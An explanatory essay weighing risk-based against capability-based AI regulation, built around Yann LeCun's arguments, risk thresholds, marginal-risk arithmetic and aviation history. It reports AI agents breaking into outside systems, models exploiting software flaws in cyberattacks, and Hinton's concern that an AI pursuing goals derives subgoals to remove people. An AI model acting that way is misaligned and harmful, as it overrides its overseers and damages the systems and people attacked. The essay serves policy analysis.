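# Should AI Regulation Target Potential Risks or Demonstrated Capabilities?

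## What the dispute is about

Governments that write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about when those rules should begin to apply. Some want to regulate for potential risks, meaning harms that a present or future system might cause but has not yet caused. Others would regulate only for demonstrated capabilities, meaning things AI systems have already done in a controlled test or in real use. The argument is mostly about general-purpose models, which can write text, produce software and do many other tasks, and especially about frontier models, the most capable of these at a given time. It reached a wide public in 2023, the year after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, when heads of AI companies and some well-known scientists warned that the technology might one day threaten human survival.

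### LeCun's interview of October 2023

The best-known reply to those warnings came from Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks, the technique behind current AI. According to PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*, LeCun told the Financial Times on 19 October 2023 that the debate on existential risk was "very premature". (Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects.) He thought it would stay premature until someone had a design for a system able to "rival a cat in terms of learning capabilities". He also said that "regulating research and development in AI is incredibly counterproductive", and likened it to regulating aviation before modern aircraft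 existed.

LeCun's two claims are easy to confuse. The remark about the cat concerns a debate, and its condition is a design, which could exist on paper well before anyone builds the system. The remark about regulation concerns research and development. Gizmodo's *Meta's Chief AI Guy Says Don't Regulate Us* merged them into the view that AI is "too dumb to regulate now", and the interview has mostly circulated in that form. Digital Watch's *AI pioneer says concerns over AI are exaggerated* describes a later Wall Street Journal interview in which LeCun again compared language models with a cat.

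LeCun was speaking shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*, he called OpenAI and Google DeepMind "consistently over-optimistic" about human-like AI. Business Insider's *You're wrongly conditioned by sci-fi to believe robots want to kill humans* (2023) notes that their chief executives, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, had signed a public statement that May comparing the possible danger of extinction from AI to nuclear war, as had Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic. LeCun attributed the calls for regulation to a "superiority complex" at leading companies and said that they wanted "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety". Regulatory capture means that regulation comes to serve the firms it is supposed to restrain, and LeCun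 worried that safety rules would entrench the largest developers. Meta also had a stake in this, since it let outsiders download its Llama models and build on them.

In a Twitter post described in The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*, LeCun also accused fellow scientists Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell of "fear-mongering" that gave corporate lobbyists ammunition. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* responded to the charge of regulatory capture in the week of the summit, objecting that a safety rule does not have to favor incumbents and that some of their challengers were also asking for government intervention.

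LeCun supported some regulation. The Star's *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech* (2021) quotes him as "generally in favour of regulating a particular application rather than a technology". In *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), a month before the Financial Times interview, he told a US Senate committee that Meta welcomed work with regulators on "appropriate transparency requirements, red teaming standards, and safety mitigations". Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find out how it can go wrong. A red teaming standard can apply to a model before anyone has built a product on it, so LeCun's distinction between the technology and its applications is less sharp than the Star's headline suggests.

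### Three questions in one

A hypothetical case helps separate the issues that this dispute conflates. Suppose a company is about to train a model, and nobody knows yet whether it will be able to find security flaws in widely used software and write code that exploits them. If it can, criminals could use it to break into computers, and the engineers who maintain the software could use it to find and repair the flaws.

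One question is what the law should regulate. It could regulate research, for instance by requiring a licence to train a model; the trained model, by requiring tests or limiting who may have it; or only the model's uses. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, favoured the last option in a statement on the website of US Senator Chuck Schumer, calling regulation of applications necessary and regulation of the technology "ill-advised". His examples were medical devices, loan and insurance underwriting, self-driving cars and social media, where people can say fairly well which outcomes they want. The flaw-finding model is harder to regulate this way, because searching a program for weaknesses is the same activity whether the searcher means to repair them or to break in. Breaking in is already a crime, and an attacker has decided to commit it anyway.

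The European Union's AI Act, as presented on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, excludes from its definition of "general-purpose AI model" any model used for research, development or prototyping before its release on the market. Under that definition, the flaw-finder could be fully able to attack real systems while still in a laboratory, yet not count as a general-purpose AI model.

A separate question is what triggers the rule. The trigger can be a possible harm, in which case the company must act because a model of this kind might turn out to be dangerous. It can be a capability the model has shown in testing, such as exploiting flaws in an evaluation. Or it can be an actual harm, such as a break-in at a hospital. The trigger does not settle what the rule regulates. After a first attack, a legislature might restrict the training of every similar model, which would regulate research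 in response to actual harm. Or, before any accident, it might bar untested models from power stations, which would regulate use in response to a possible harm. LeCun answers both questions when he objects to regulating research and also says that the systems people fear do not exist, but someone could accept either answer without the other.

The dispute is also about how much evidence a regulator needs. Suppose a model exploits four of ten flaws that testers planted in a practice system. One regulator might require proof that the model could do the same to a real, well-defended network, and find this score insufficient. Another might require the company to show that the model could not, and find the same score alarming. Both use a tested capability as the trigger for regulation, but they reach opposite results because they put the burden of proof on different parties. Some companies have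 already followed something like the second, stricter standard. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, although nobody had shown that they would.

Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem the evidence dilemma. AI abilities change faster than evidence about their effects accumulates, so a government that acts early may adopt useless or harmful rules, and one that waits for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

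### What "demonstrated" can mean

The phrase "demonstrated capabilities" sounds like a plain demand for facts, but people use it for three different kinds of fact.

On the narrowest reading of "demonstrated", something counts only when it is already hurting people. Many harms meet this test. Bengio and colleagues list scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery among the documented harms, though they add that systematic data on how common these are remains scarce. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two cyberattacks that Anthropic investigated in 2025. In the earlier one, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and extort money from them. In the later one, a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out 80 to 90% of the tactical work in a spying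 campaign. This reading leaves out dangers that have no victims yet, such as loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably predict, steer or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues point out that the evidence for risks that depend on future abilities consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory.

On a looser reading, a dangerous ability counts once a system has shown it in a test, even if no one has been harmed. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview, a real counterpart to the invented flaw-finder, could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. The oldest flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has also run simulated cyberattacks, and The Decoder's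 *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a new Claude Mythos model completed all of them. Simulations have no victims, so someone who requires actual harm can accept all these results and still say that no harm has occurred.

LeCun's cat comparison fits a third reading, in which the thing to demonstrate is general ability above some level. He finds broad abilities missing from current systems: learning, planning, and a world model, meaning an internal representation of how the surroundings behave that lets a system predict the results of its actions. His level is fixed, and on his account no system had reached it. The AI Act also has a concept of general ability, but its level moves with the field. It defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities on record for the most advanced general-purpose models,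 so some model always meets the level.

A single model can satisfy one of these readings and fail the others. If the flaw-finder reliably breaks into practice systems, it has demonstrated a dangerous ability, but it has harmed nobody, and the test doesn't show how its learning compares with a cat's. Two people who both tell a legislature to "wait for demonstrated capabilities" may therefore disagree about whether that condition has been met.

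### Why capability is not the same as risk

A capability is something a system can do. The AI Act and the *International AI Safety Report* both define risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Some laws single out catastrophic risk, the risk of very large harm, and define it by a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

The step from one to the other can be written out. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, break the risk from a type of cyberattack into the number of attackers (N), the attempts each makes in a year (f), the chance that an attempt succeeds (p) and the damage when it does (D). In the simplest case the expected damage per year is

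R = N × f × p × D.

The marginal risk of the flaw-finder is the risk it adds to what people could already do without it. In an example with invented numbers, 100 criminals who don't have the model each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million in damage. That gives 20 successful attacks and $20 million in damage a year. If the company releases the model to everyone, another 50 criminals join in and the success rate doubles to 4%, which gives 60 successful attacks and $60 million in damage. The marginal risk is the $40 million difference.

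Suppose instead that the company first gives the model only to the engineers who maintain the software, and they fix enough flaws to cut the original criminals' success rate to 1%. Damage falls to $10 million, half of what it was before the model existed. The model and its test score are the same in both cases. Anthropic took a similar course with Mythos Preview, offering it as a restricted research preview to participants in a programme called Project Glasswing.

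Real estimates are much rougher than this arithmetic. Murray and colleagues work with ranges of expert judgement and simulate many combinations of them. The AI available at the time raised the expected damage in seven of their nine attack scenarios, and no single factor accounted for the rise across the scenarios. They advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now.

Because risk is very hard to estimate, regulators and companies often measure something else. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish three kinds of limit. A risk threshold is a level of expected harm, stated as likelihood and severity, above which an activity is unacceptable. Under US aviation guidance, for example, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A capability threshold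 is a level of tested ability that triggers particular safeguards or duties. A compute threshold is an amount of calculation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), above which a rule applies. Compute is easy to measure but a poor indicator of danger. Capability is a better indicator than compute and easier to estimate than risk, but Koessler and colleagues call it an imperfect proxy because harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well prepared their targets are. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that, for any risk threshold, different evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict on a model.

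### One model under four kinds of rule

The table lists typical duties under each kind of rule, from the planning of the flaw-finding model to the first attack. An actual law could mix them.

| Kind of rule | Before training | After testing | At release | After a first attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on uses only | No duty | No duty | Each product built on the model must meet the safety rules for its own field | Police pursue the attacker; regulators examine any product involved |
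| Rule triggered by actual harm | No duty | No duty | The company may release the model | The company must report the attack and correct or withdraw the model; regulators may restrict similar models |
| Rule triggered by tested capability | The company says which tests it will run and which result will count | If the model passes the set level, the company must guard it against theft and limit access | Release may go ahead only with safeguards that match the result | The company tests again; regulators lower the set level if the attack came from a model beneath it |
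| Rule triggered by possible harm | The company must notify a regulator or obtain permission, and explain why training is safe | The company must show that the model lacks the ability or that its safeguards hold | Release waits until the regulator accepts that case | Regulators suspend access and tighten the conditions for the next training run |

Before training there is no model to test, so any substantive duty at that stage has to rest on a forecast or a stand-in such as planned compute. Rejecting regulation of potential risks therefore effectively rules out restricting the training of a new model because of the model itself. The capability rule and the harm rule diverge at the testing stage, where the capability rule's effect depends heavily on how its threshold is worded. According to Jackson and colleagues' summary, OpenAI's "High" level covers a model that automates the discovery and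 exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". Amazon's critical level covers a model that a moderately skilled person could use to find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them. A model that finds four of ten planted flaws might cross one of these thresholds, both or neither.

Every rule in the table produces some response by the time of the first attack, but the responses are not equally useful. The company can cut off access if it kept the model on its own servers, but if it published the model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, other people have copies and nobody can recall them.

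The rows also differ in how much they restrict companies. Some contain process rules, which require testing, documentation or reporting but leave a company free to build and release what it likes. Examples are announcing the tests in advance, notifying a regulator and reporting an attack. Others contain substantive rules, which restrict what a company may build, release or do, such as by limiting access or requiring permission. In much of the public debate, people treat a reporting duty and a ban as the same proposal. But a government that is unsure whether the flaw-finder will ever work could reasonably want to hear about it without wanting to stop it.

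People take four positions on these choices. LeCun and those who agree with him hold that current AI is too limited to justify regulating its development, and that the law should deal with products. Supporters of harm-based regulation want lawmakers to respond to evidence of injuries and losses that AI has caused. Advocates of precaution would act before anyone has demonstrated a danger, because evidence of the gravest harms might come too late to help. Supporters of capability triggers would write duties in advance that take effect when tests show an AI system has certain capabilities.

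## The case that present AI is too limited to justify regulating its development

LeCun's remark about the cat compresses an argument that he has spread over several years of lectures, interviews and testimony. In its strongest form, it runs like this:

1. An AI system can escape human control only if it understands how the world works and can plan its own actions in it.
2. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, can do neither. A house cat can do both.
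3. Larger models and more text will not close that gap. Closing it will take several new ideas and a different kind of system.
4. Nobody yet has a design for such a system that works, so nobody can tell how it would fail or which rules would make it safer.
5. Such systems will develop gradually, and their builders will be able to make them safe along the way.
6. Rules on research and development do damage now, because they slow open research and leave AI in the hands of a few large companies.
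7. Rules on products can deal with the harm that present AI does.

Governments should therefore regulate AI products but not research and development, at least until someone can design a machine that learns as well as a cat.

The argument depends on the claim about damage. If rules on research did no damage, a government that shared LeCun's low opinion of present AI could still adopt them as a precaution against a danger that might never come. He has argued at length that language models lack understanding and that training them on more text will not change that. He has said much less in defence of the opening premise, which also leaves out people who use a limited system to do harm.

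### What a cat has and a language model lacks

In May 2024, a departing OpenAI researcher wrote about the need to control AI much smarter than people. LeCun replied on X that the field first needed "the beginning of a hint of a design" for something smarter than a house cat. In a Wall Street Journal interview that October, summarized in Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*, he said that cats have lasting memory, some ability to reason and plan, and a mental model of the physical world, and that the leading AI models, including Meta's own, have none of these.

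The mental model matters most because planning depends on it. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with a Google executive, LeCun says that this kind of model, called a world model, predicts the next state of the world from the present state and an imagined action, one step at a time. A cat looking up at a shelf can in effect try out a jump before making it and pick another route if the jump looks bad, even in a room it has never seen before.

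A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. LeCun objects that developers must therefore train it for every sort of question people may ask it. They can pay experts to write sample answers to common questions, but there is no limit to the uncommon ones, and a system that seemed brilliant can fail on an odd version of a familiar problem. The model's memory is also limited, because the numbers it learned in training stay fixed while people use it. Developers can save notes and feed them back in as text, but the model doesn't learn from the day's events as a cat does.

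LeCun also has a mathematical argument against trusting long answers from such models. In LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at the University of Washington, he supposes that every token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. The chance that an answer of n tokens is still correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If each token has an independent 1% chance of making the answer wrong, a 100-token answer has about a 37% chance of being correct, and a 1,000-token answer has about a 1 in 23,000 chance. LeCun concluded that the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

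The formula holds only if errors are independent, equally likely at every step and impossible to undo. It doesn't apply to a system that notices a mistake and goes back, or that writes many answers and keeps the best. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun acknowledges the second method but says that systems using it are "no longer pure LLMs" and perform a very primitive kind of search. That is a fair point about terminology, but regulators have to deal with the systems companies sell. A Claude Mythos model has completed simulated cyberattacks that take many dependent steps.

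### The child's eyes and the teenager's driving lessons

To show that text alone cannot teach a machine how the world works, LeCun compares the data used to train a language model with what a child takes in by sight. These are the figures in his 2024 lecture:

| | Language model | Four-year-old child |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 10¹³ tokens, or 0.75 × 10¹³ words | 16,000 waking hours, or 5.76 × 10⁷ seconds |
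| Data rate | 2 bytes per token | 2 million optic nerve fibres, each carrying about 10 bytes a second |
| Total | 2 × 10¹³ bytes | about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes |

The child's total is about 58 times the model's, which LeCun rounds to 50. A person reading eight hours a day at 250 words a minute would need about 170,000 years to read the model's text. In a podcast interview excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, LeCun concluded that most of what people know comes from observing and interacting with the world, and that nothing animals learn has to do with language.

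One objection is that most of what a child sees is repetition, since one second of looking at a kitchen is much like the next. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) reports LeCun's answer that self-supervised learning needs this redundancy. In self-supervised learning, a system learns by predicting a hidden part of its data from the rest. This works only when the parts depend on one another, so the system would learn nothing from a video with no redundancy.

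The figure of ten bytes a second is less secure, because by July 2026 LeCun was giving a different comparison. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he put both the child and the model at about 10¹⁴ bytes, with the text now taking 400,000 years to read. The child's total comes to 10¹⁴ bytes if each nerve fibre carries one byte a second, so the ratio of 50 to 1 no longer holds. Four years of looking around still supply as much raw data as several thousand lifetimes of reading, but this shows only that sight is a rich source of data, and no longer that language models are short of data by comparison.

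The number of bytes a learner receives is also a poor measure of how much they learn. Children born blind receive almost none of this visual data and still learn to reason and plan. LeCun could reply that they learn from touch, sound and movement, none of which is text. That reply would preserve his claim that people learn mostly from contact with the world, but the count of optic nerve fibres would no longer provide much support for it.

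Yann LeCun told the Financial Times in 2023 that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, but that no fully autonomous car could train itself to do the same. He later told an audience at Columbia University that existing autonomous cars "cheat", and that nobody yet has "level-5 automation", meaning a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could (Currin, 2024, *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*). A robot taxi that drives safely after enormous amounts of training doesn't refute his argument, which is about how quickly the driver learned.

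The teenager does bring 17 years of experience to the first lesson. She already knows that a child may follow a ball into the road and that a heavy car takes longer to stop. LeCun would agree, since he considers this knowledge the world model and thinks the 20 hours merely adapt it to a car. The example is good evidence that people reuse what they know more efficiently than machines do, but it doesn't show what a machine can do after the extra training it needs.

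### A machine that plans within limits

LeCun wants to replace the language model with what he calls objective-driven AI. It has separate parts for perceiving the world, predicting it, remembering it, scoring possible futures and choosing actions. Suppose a household robot has to carry a pan of boiling water to the sink. Its perception module estimates the present state of the kitchen, s₀. Its actor module proposes a sequence of movements, and the world model predicts the state that would follow each one: s₁, s₂ and so on up to the final state, s_T. A task objective measures how far the final state is from the goal. Guardrail objectives, which the system can't change, measure danger in every state along the way. The robot looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost:

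total cost = task cost(s_T) + guardrail cost(s₁) + … + guardrail cost(s_T).

Suppose the robot can take two routes to the sink, and the task cost rises slightly with time. With invented numbers, the short route has a task cost of 5 but passes close to a toddler, which adds a guardrail cost of 1,000. The long route has a task cost of 12 and no guardrail cost, so the robot takes it. The robot needs no earlier example of a toddler near boiling water, as long as its world model predicts the danger and the guardrail assigns a high cost to it.

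Engineers already use this method, called model predictive control, to run machinery whose behaviour they can describe with equations. LeCun wants the machine to learn its own world model, mainly from video. He says it can't do this by predicting every pixel, because video contains too many unpredictable details. His joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) instead learns a simplified description of a scene and predicts how that description will change. He compares it to the gas law, which relates pressure to temperature without tracking individual molecules.

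Long plans need several levels. In his lecture, LeCun describes a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. At the top level, the plan is to get to an airport. That becomes the objective for the level below, where the plan is to find a taxi, and so on down to the movements that get him out of his chair. Guardrails apply at every level. Where the world is uncertain, the system can plan for the worst case.

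LeCun expects such a machine to be controllable "by design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning adjusts a finished model with examples of good behaviour, and the model may still behave badly in situations the examples did not cover. The guardrails in his design would affect every choice as the machine makes it. He also denies that intelligence brings a wish for power. If the smartest people wanted to dominate others, he told the Financial Times, Albert Einstein and other scientists would have been rich and powerful.

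Geoffrey Hinton's objection doesn't depend on any such wish. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), he warns that an AI system pursuing whatever goal people give it may derive subgoals that lead it to want people out of the way. LeCun's machine would constantly derive subgoals, since that is how it would get to Paris. LeCun relies on guardrails at each level to prevent harm, but they work only as far as people can express the harm as a cost and the world model can foresee it. If the world model doesn't predict the way a plan would hurt someone, the guardrail cost is zero.

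This part of the argument is also in tension with the rest. LeCun told Manyika that machines with the intelligence of animals or people still require "a few conceptual breakthroughs". If nobody knows enough about how such machines will work to say that they would be dangerous, nobody knows enough to say that they would be controllable either. His design provides a reason for hope and a research programme, but a legislature can't rely on it as a safety case.

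### Products, open models and large firms

LeCun sees AI as a technology still in the laboratory, so he would have regulators judge products by what they do. Automatic emergency braking in cars, one of his own examples, shows how well this can work. It uses convolutional neural networks, a kind of image-recognition system that he helped to invent, but a regulator can require a car to stop in time without having any view on how to train a neural network. LeCun told Manyika that these brakes have become mandatory in Europe and have cut frontal collisions by 40%.

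LeCun considers rules on AI research insulting as well as mistaken. According to The Decoder, he wrote that calling for regulation of AI research and development implies that the people doing it are incompetent, reckless, self-destructive or evil. But governments inspect aircraft factories without believing any of this about the engineers. Competent and well-meaning people also make errors, and LeCun said in 2026 that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

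LeCun wants powerful models to be open, meaning that anyone can download, study and adapt them. He told the US Senate in 2023 that openness lets outside researchers find and fix weaknesses, and that the internet runs largely on open-source software. He did not say that every model should be open, and he praised the voluntary safety commitments that Meta and other companies had made to the White House. By 2026 he also conceded that safety or geopolitics might justify holding back some research, but he warned, "The more secretive you become, the more you slow yourself down." Critics worry more about misuse. In 2023 the Financial Times reported their fears of cyber warfare and bioterrorism alongside his case for openness. Product rules do little about either threat, because someone planning an attack with a downloaded model isn't selling a product.

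LeCun opposes rules on AI development in large part because he fears concentrated power. In a post reproduced in the forum thread *Regulate Us!*, he predicted that the campaign against AI risk, if successful, would lead to a "catastrophe" in which a small number of companies control AI. A year later he told the Columbia audience that this was the main future risk of AI. His prediction can be tested against evidence from markets.

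LeCun has also accused the leading companies of claiming that only they can be trusted to build AI safely. When Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, made a similar charge against Anthropic, the company replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had never claimed that only Anthropic could build safe AI, and had called for a national transparency standard that would bind Anthropic as well (Fortune, 2025). A transparency standard would burden a small competitor less than a licence to train models would, but it would still apply to development, where LeCun wants no rules.

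All the parties have money at stake. In May 2026, LeCun warned that chief executives have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell" (Capacity, *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’*, 2026). A company such as Anthropic or OpenAI gains when customers believe that its models are extraordinarily capable, and may also gain if safety rules are too expensive for smaller rivals.

LeCun is in a similar position. Until late 2025 he worked for Meta, which had built its AI strategy on open models and depended on AI for much of its business. He then left to start AMI Labs, where he is executive chairman, and raised a reported $1 billion to develop world models. Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, notes that he was criticising rival laboratories while raising money for his own alternative. His investors will gain most if he is right that language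 models are a dead end.

These interests are a reason to check his claims, but they don't fully explain them. LeCun was calling language models limited while Meta was spending heavily on them, and he included Meta's models in that criticism. In 2023 he said the debate on existential risk could wait until there was a design for a machine that learns like a cat. His new company, AMI Labs, is now trying to produce such a design, and if it succeeds, the debate should begin by his own standard.

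### Regulating jets in 1925

The Financial Times reported in 2023 that LeCun compared regulating leading-edge AI models to regulating the jet airline industry in 1925, before anyone had invented jet aircraft.

The year he chose is awkward for his argument, because in May 1926 the US Congress passed the Air Commerce Act, the first federal law on civil aviation safety. It made the Secretary of Commerce responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and investigating accidents. The aircraft it covered at the time all had propellers. Many people in the young industry wanted the law because they expected few passengers until flying became safer.

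Jets and the rules for them came later. The first jet flew in Germany in 1939, and the first jet airliner, the British de Havilland Comet, began carrying passengers in 1952. In early 1954, two Comets broke up in the air within three months of each other, and British authorities withdrew the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness. Investigators put a Comet fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside it to imitate repeated flights until the cabin wall cracked. Metal fatigue had caused the damage, and regulators tightened fatigue requirements for later airliners.

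This history gives LeCun's position some support. Nobody in 1925 could have written a sensible rule about fatigue in a jet's pressurised cabin, and even the Comet's designers, who had tested their cabin, misjudged the problem. A legislature that had tried to regulate jets before they existed would probably have got the details wrong. The Act of 1926 also did not require a licence to study aerodynamics.

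His opponents can draw more support from the history of aviation. American lawmakers regulated the aeroplanes they had without waiting for jets, and by the time jets arrived, governments already had inspectors, certificates and accident investigators. The British could ground the Comet quickly because it needed a certificate to fly. A certificate of airworthiness applies to the aircraft itself, before it carries passengers, so requiring one is closer to testing an AI model before release than to regulating only what people do with it.

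The leading AI models of 2023 already had millions of users, so they were more like the propeller aircraft of 1926. The jet corresponds to a machine that could rival a cat, which did not yet exist. Read that way, the comparison supports a narrower conclusion than LeCun drew: governments should not write detailed safety rules for machines nobody has designed, but they may well regulate the ones already in use. Aviation regulators also learned from crashes that killed dozens of people at a time. Anyone who thinks an AI accident could be far larger, or permanent, will doubt that AI regulators can learn in the same way.

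### LeCun's view in autumn 2026

Three years after the Financial Times interview, LeCun dismissed the risk of extinction more emphatically. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), a Fortune interview published on 1 October, he said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He also had "zero concerns" about that year's incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, which he blamed on poor human oversight and design. He called Amodei "deluded", and described the warnings from Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman as "incredibly destructive" and the worst marketing campaign imaginable. Calling the warnings bad marketing seems to conflict with his earlier charge that they serve the companies' interests, though a company could frighten its customers and still benefit from rules that keep out competitors.

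Forlini describes LeCun as the only one of the three 2018 Turing Award winners who is not deeply concerned about AI's risks. Some other senior researchers agree with him. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term" and says that talk of it does great harm once it dominates public debate. Bengio told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that he hoped LeCun was right, but that governments should be involved because competition and the profit motive alone would not protect the public.

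When LeCun spoke in Seoul on 12 October, journalists asked him about proposals to slow AI development. He said that AI taking over the world was science fiction and that present AI was not smart enough to control humanity. He also said that AI advances gradually in many fields, so a superhuman system could not suddenly appear and take charge (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, on the Korean news site iNews24).

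Two of his remarks in Seoul differed from what he had said before. He said that developers can fine-tune language models so that they don't give dangerous answers. In his 2024 lecture, he had called the same kind of model "not controllable" and proposed objective-driven AI as the remedy. He also said that, with suitable safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. In 2023, he had used jets to argue against regulating AI yet. In 2026, he assumed there would be safety standards, but did not say who should set them or whether they should apply to research.

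He also said that mathematics and software development are exceptions to his verdict that present AI mostly replays knowledge people have already accumulated. In 2024 he had listed mathematics, reasoning and planning among the things language models do badly, and had credited them only with helping to write code. These two fields are different, his conversation with Manyika suggests, because a computer can run a program or check a proof, so developers can have a model produce many attempts, keep the ones that work and train it on the results. No comparable check exists for most questions about the physical world.

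The exception doesn't contradict his claim about cats, which can't write software but can still do things a language model can't, such as stalk a bird. But it weakens the case against regulating AI development in cybersecurity, the field that worries several governments and companies most. Finding and exploiting security flaws requires skill in software far more than an understanding of how objects fall, and a test can show whether an attack has worked.

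## The case for regulating on evidence of actual harm

Supporters of harm-based regulation believe that the more a rule restricts people, the stronger the evidence for it should be. They don't need to share LeCun's low opinion of present AI to believe this. Someone who expects AI to become very dangerous can still hold that a legislature should not ban or license anything based on a guess.

People who accept this principle disagree about which laws follow from it. Some scholars want researchers to measure how much danger AI adds before governments adopt far-reaching rules. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think nobody can give a usable estimate of extinction risk, and they would rather make society more resilient than restrict who may build AI. Researchers who study discrimination, surveillance and labour think there is already enough evidence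 of harm, and they want strict rules now.

### Strong evidence for strong rules

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (September 2024), Bommasani, Arora and 15 colleagues argued that if governments pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk behind it "should meet a high evidentiary standard". They held this view even though they thought much more powerful and risky models were likely to appear in the near future. They wanted an early warning system in place before then, combining laboratory tests for dangerous abilities with reports of harm after release. They also suggested a registry of capable models. They said the compute thresholds in American and European rules had "no solid evidence" behind them.

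Their most practical idea is a blueprint that sets out in advance how the government would respond to specific conditions. One person may think there is a 5% chance that AI will soon make large cyberattacks much easier, and another may put it at 50%. They are unlikely to agree on a rule that depends on the forecast, but they might agree on what the government should do if such attacks do become easier. The conditions could include AI capabilities as well as harms, so the government could act before anyone is hurt.

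The proposal doesn't specify how much evidence is enough or which policies count as "highly committal". A duty to publish test results presumably doesn't count and a ban on training does, but most real bills lie somewhere in between. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) calls the four milestones at the end of the proposal "unworkably vague" and notes that industries have often demanded more evidence to delay regulation. It also cites a stricter version of the principle from Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who would keep to existing regulation until people understand AI's marginal risks.

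### Measuring marginal risk

Bommasani and colleagues propose measuring marginal risk, the danger that AI adds, by comparing AI models with existing technologies such as search engines. The comparison matters because a chatbot that explains how to do something harmful may only be repeating what is on the first page of search results.

Suppose testers give 100 novice volunteers web search and a new AI model, then ask them to plan how to make a harmless stand-in for a poison. Thirty produce a workable plan. A newspaper could truthfully report that 30% of novices succeeded with the AI's help. The table compares that result with three baselines, using invented numbers.

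| What volunteers have without the new model | Workable plans per 100 people | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks only | 5 | 25 |
| Web search | 24 | 6 |
| Web search and an older AI model that anyone can download | 28 | 2 |

The model is equally capable in every row, but its marginal risk ranges from 2 to 25 plans per 100 people. Web search is a sensible baseline for measuring what AI as a whole has changed. The older model is the right baseline for predicting what a single release will change, but a regulator who always used it could miss a large cumulative increase. Ten releases that each add two plans per 100 people would together add 20, even though no single release would look important.

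A high evidentiary standard also requires large trials. With 100 volunteers in each group, the difference between 24 and 30 could easily be luck, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 fewer plans to 18 more. Testers would need roughly 850 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. A small trial that finds no significant effect therefore doesn't establish that the effect is small.

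Someone with a workable plan for a biological weapon still has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and learn skills that are hard to get from written instructions. If one in twenty people with such a plan could carry it out, the six extra plans per 100 people would lead to three extra successful attacks per 1,000. Most people would never try, but a single attack could kill many people, so governments would still have to decide how much marginal risk to accept even if they could measure it exactly.

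### Why Narayanan and Kapoor reject extinction probabilities

No baseline or trial is available for extinction, so people have turned to expert estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to using these estimates to justify restrictions. They start from the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Under this principle, a government that wants companies to stop releasing open models must be able to explain the risk estimate behind that demand, and they think it can't.

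An insurer can explain its estimate of a driver's risk because it bases the estimate on the accidents of similar drivers, known as a reference class. Forecasters of AI risk have no such class, because nobody has observed a set of civilisations that built advanced AI. They have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths instead, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

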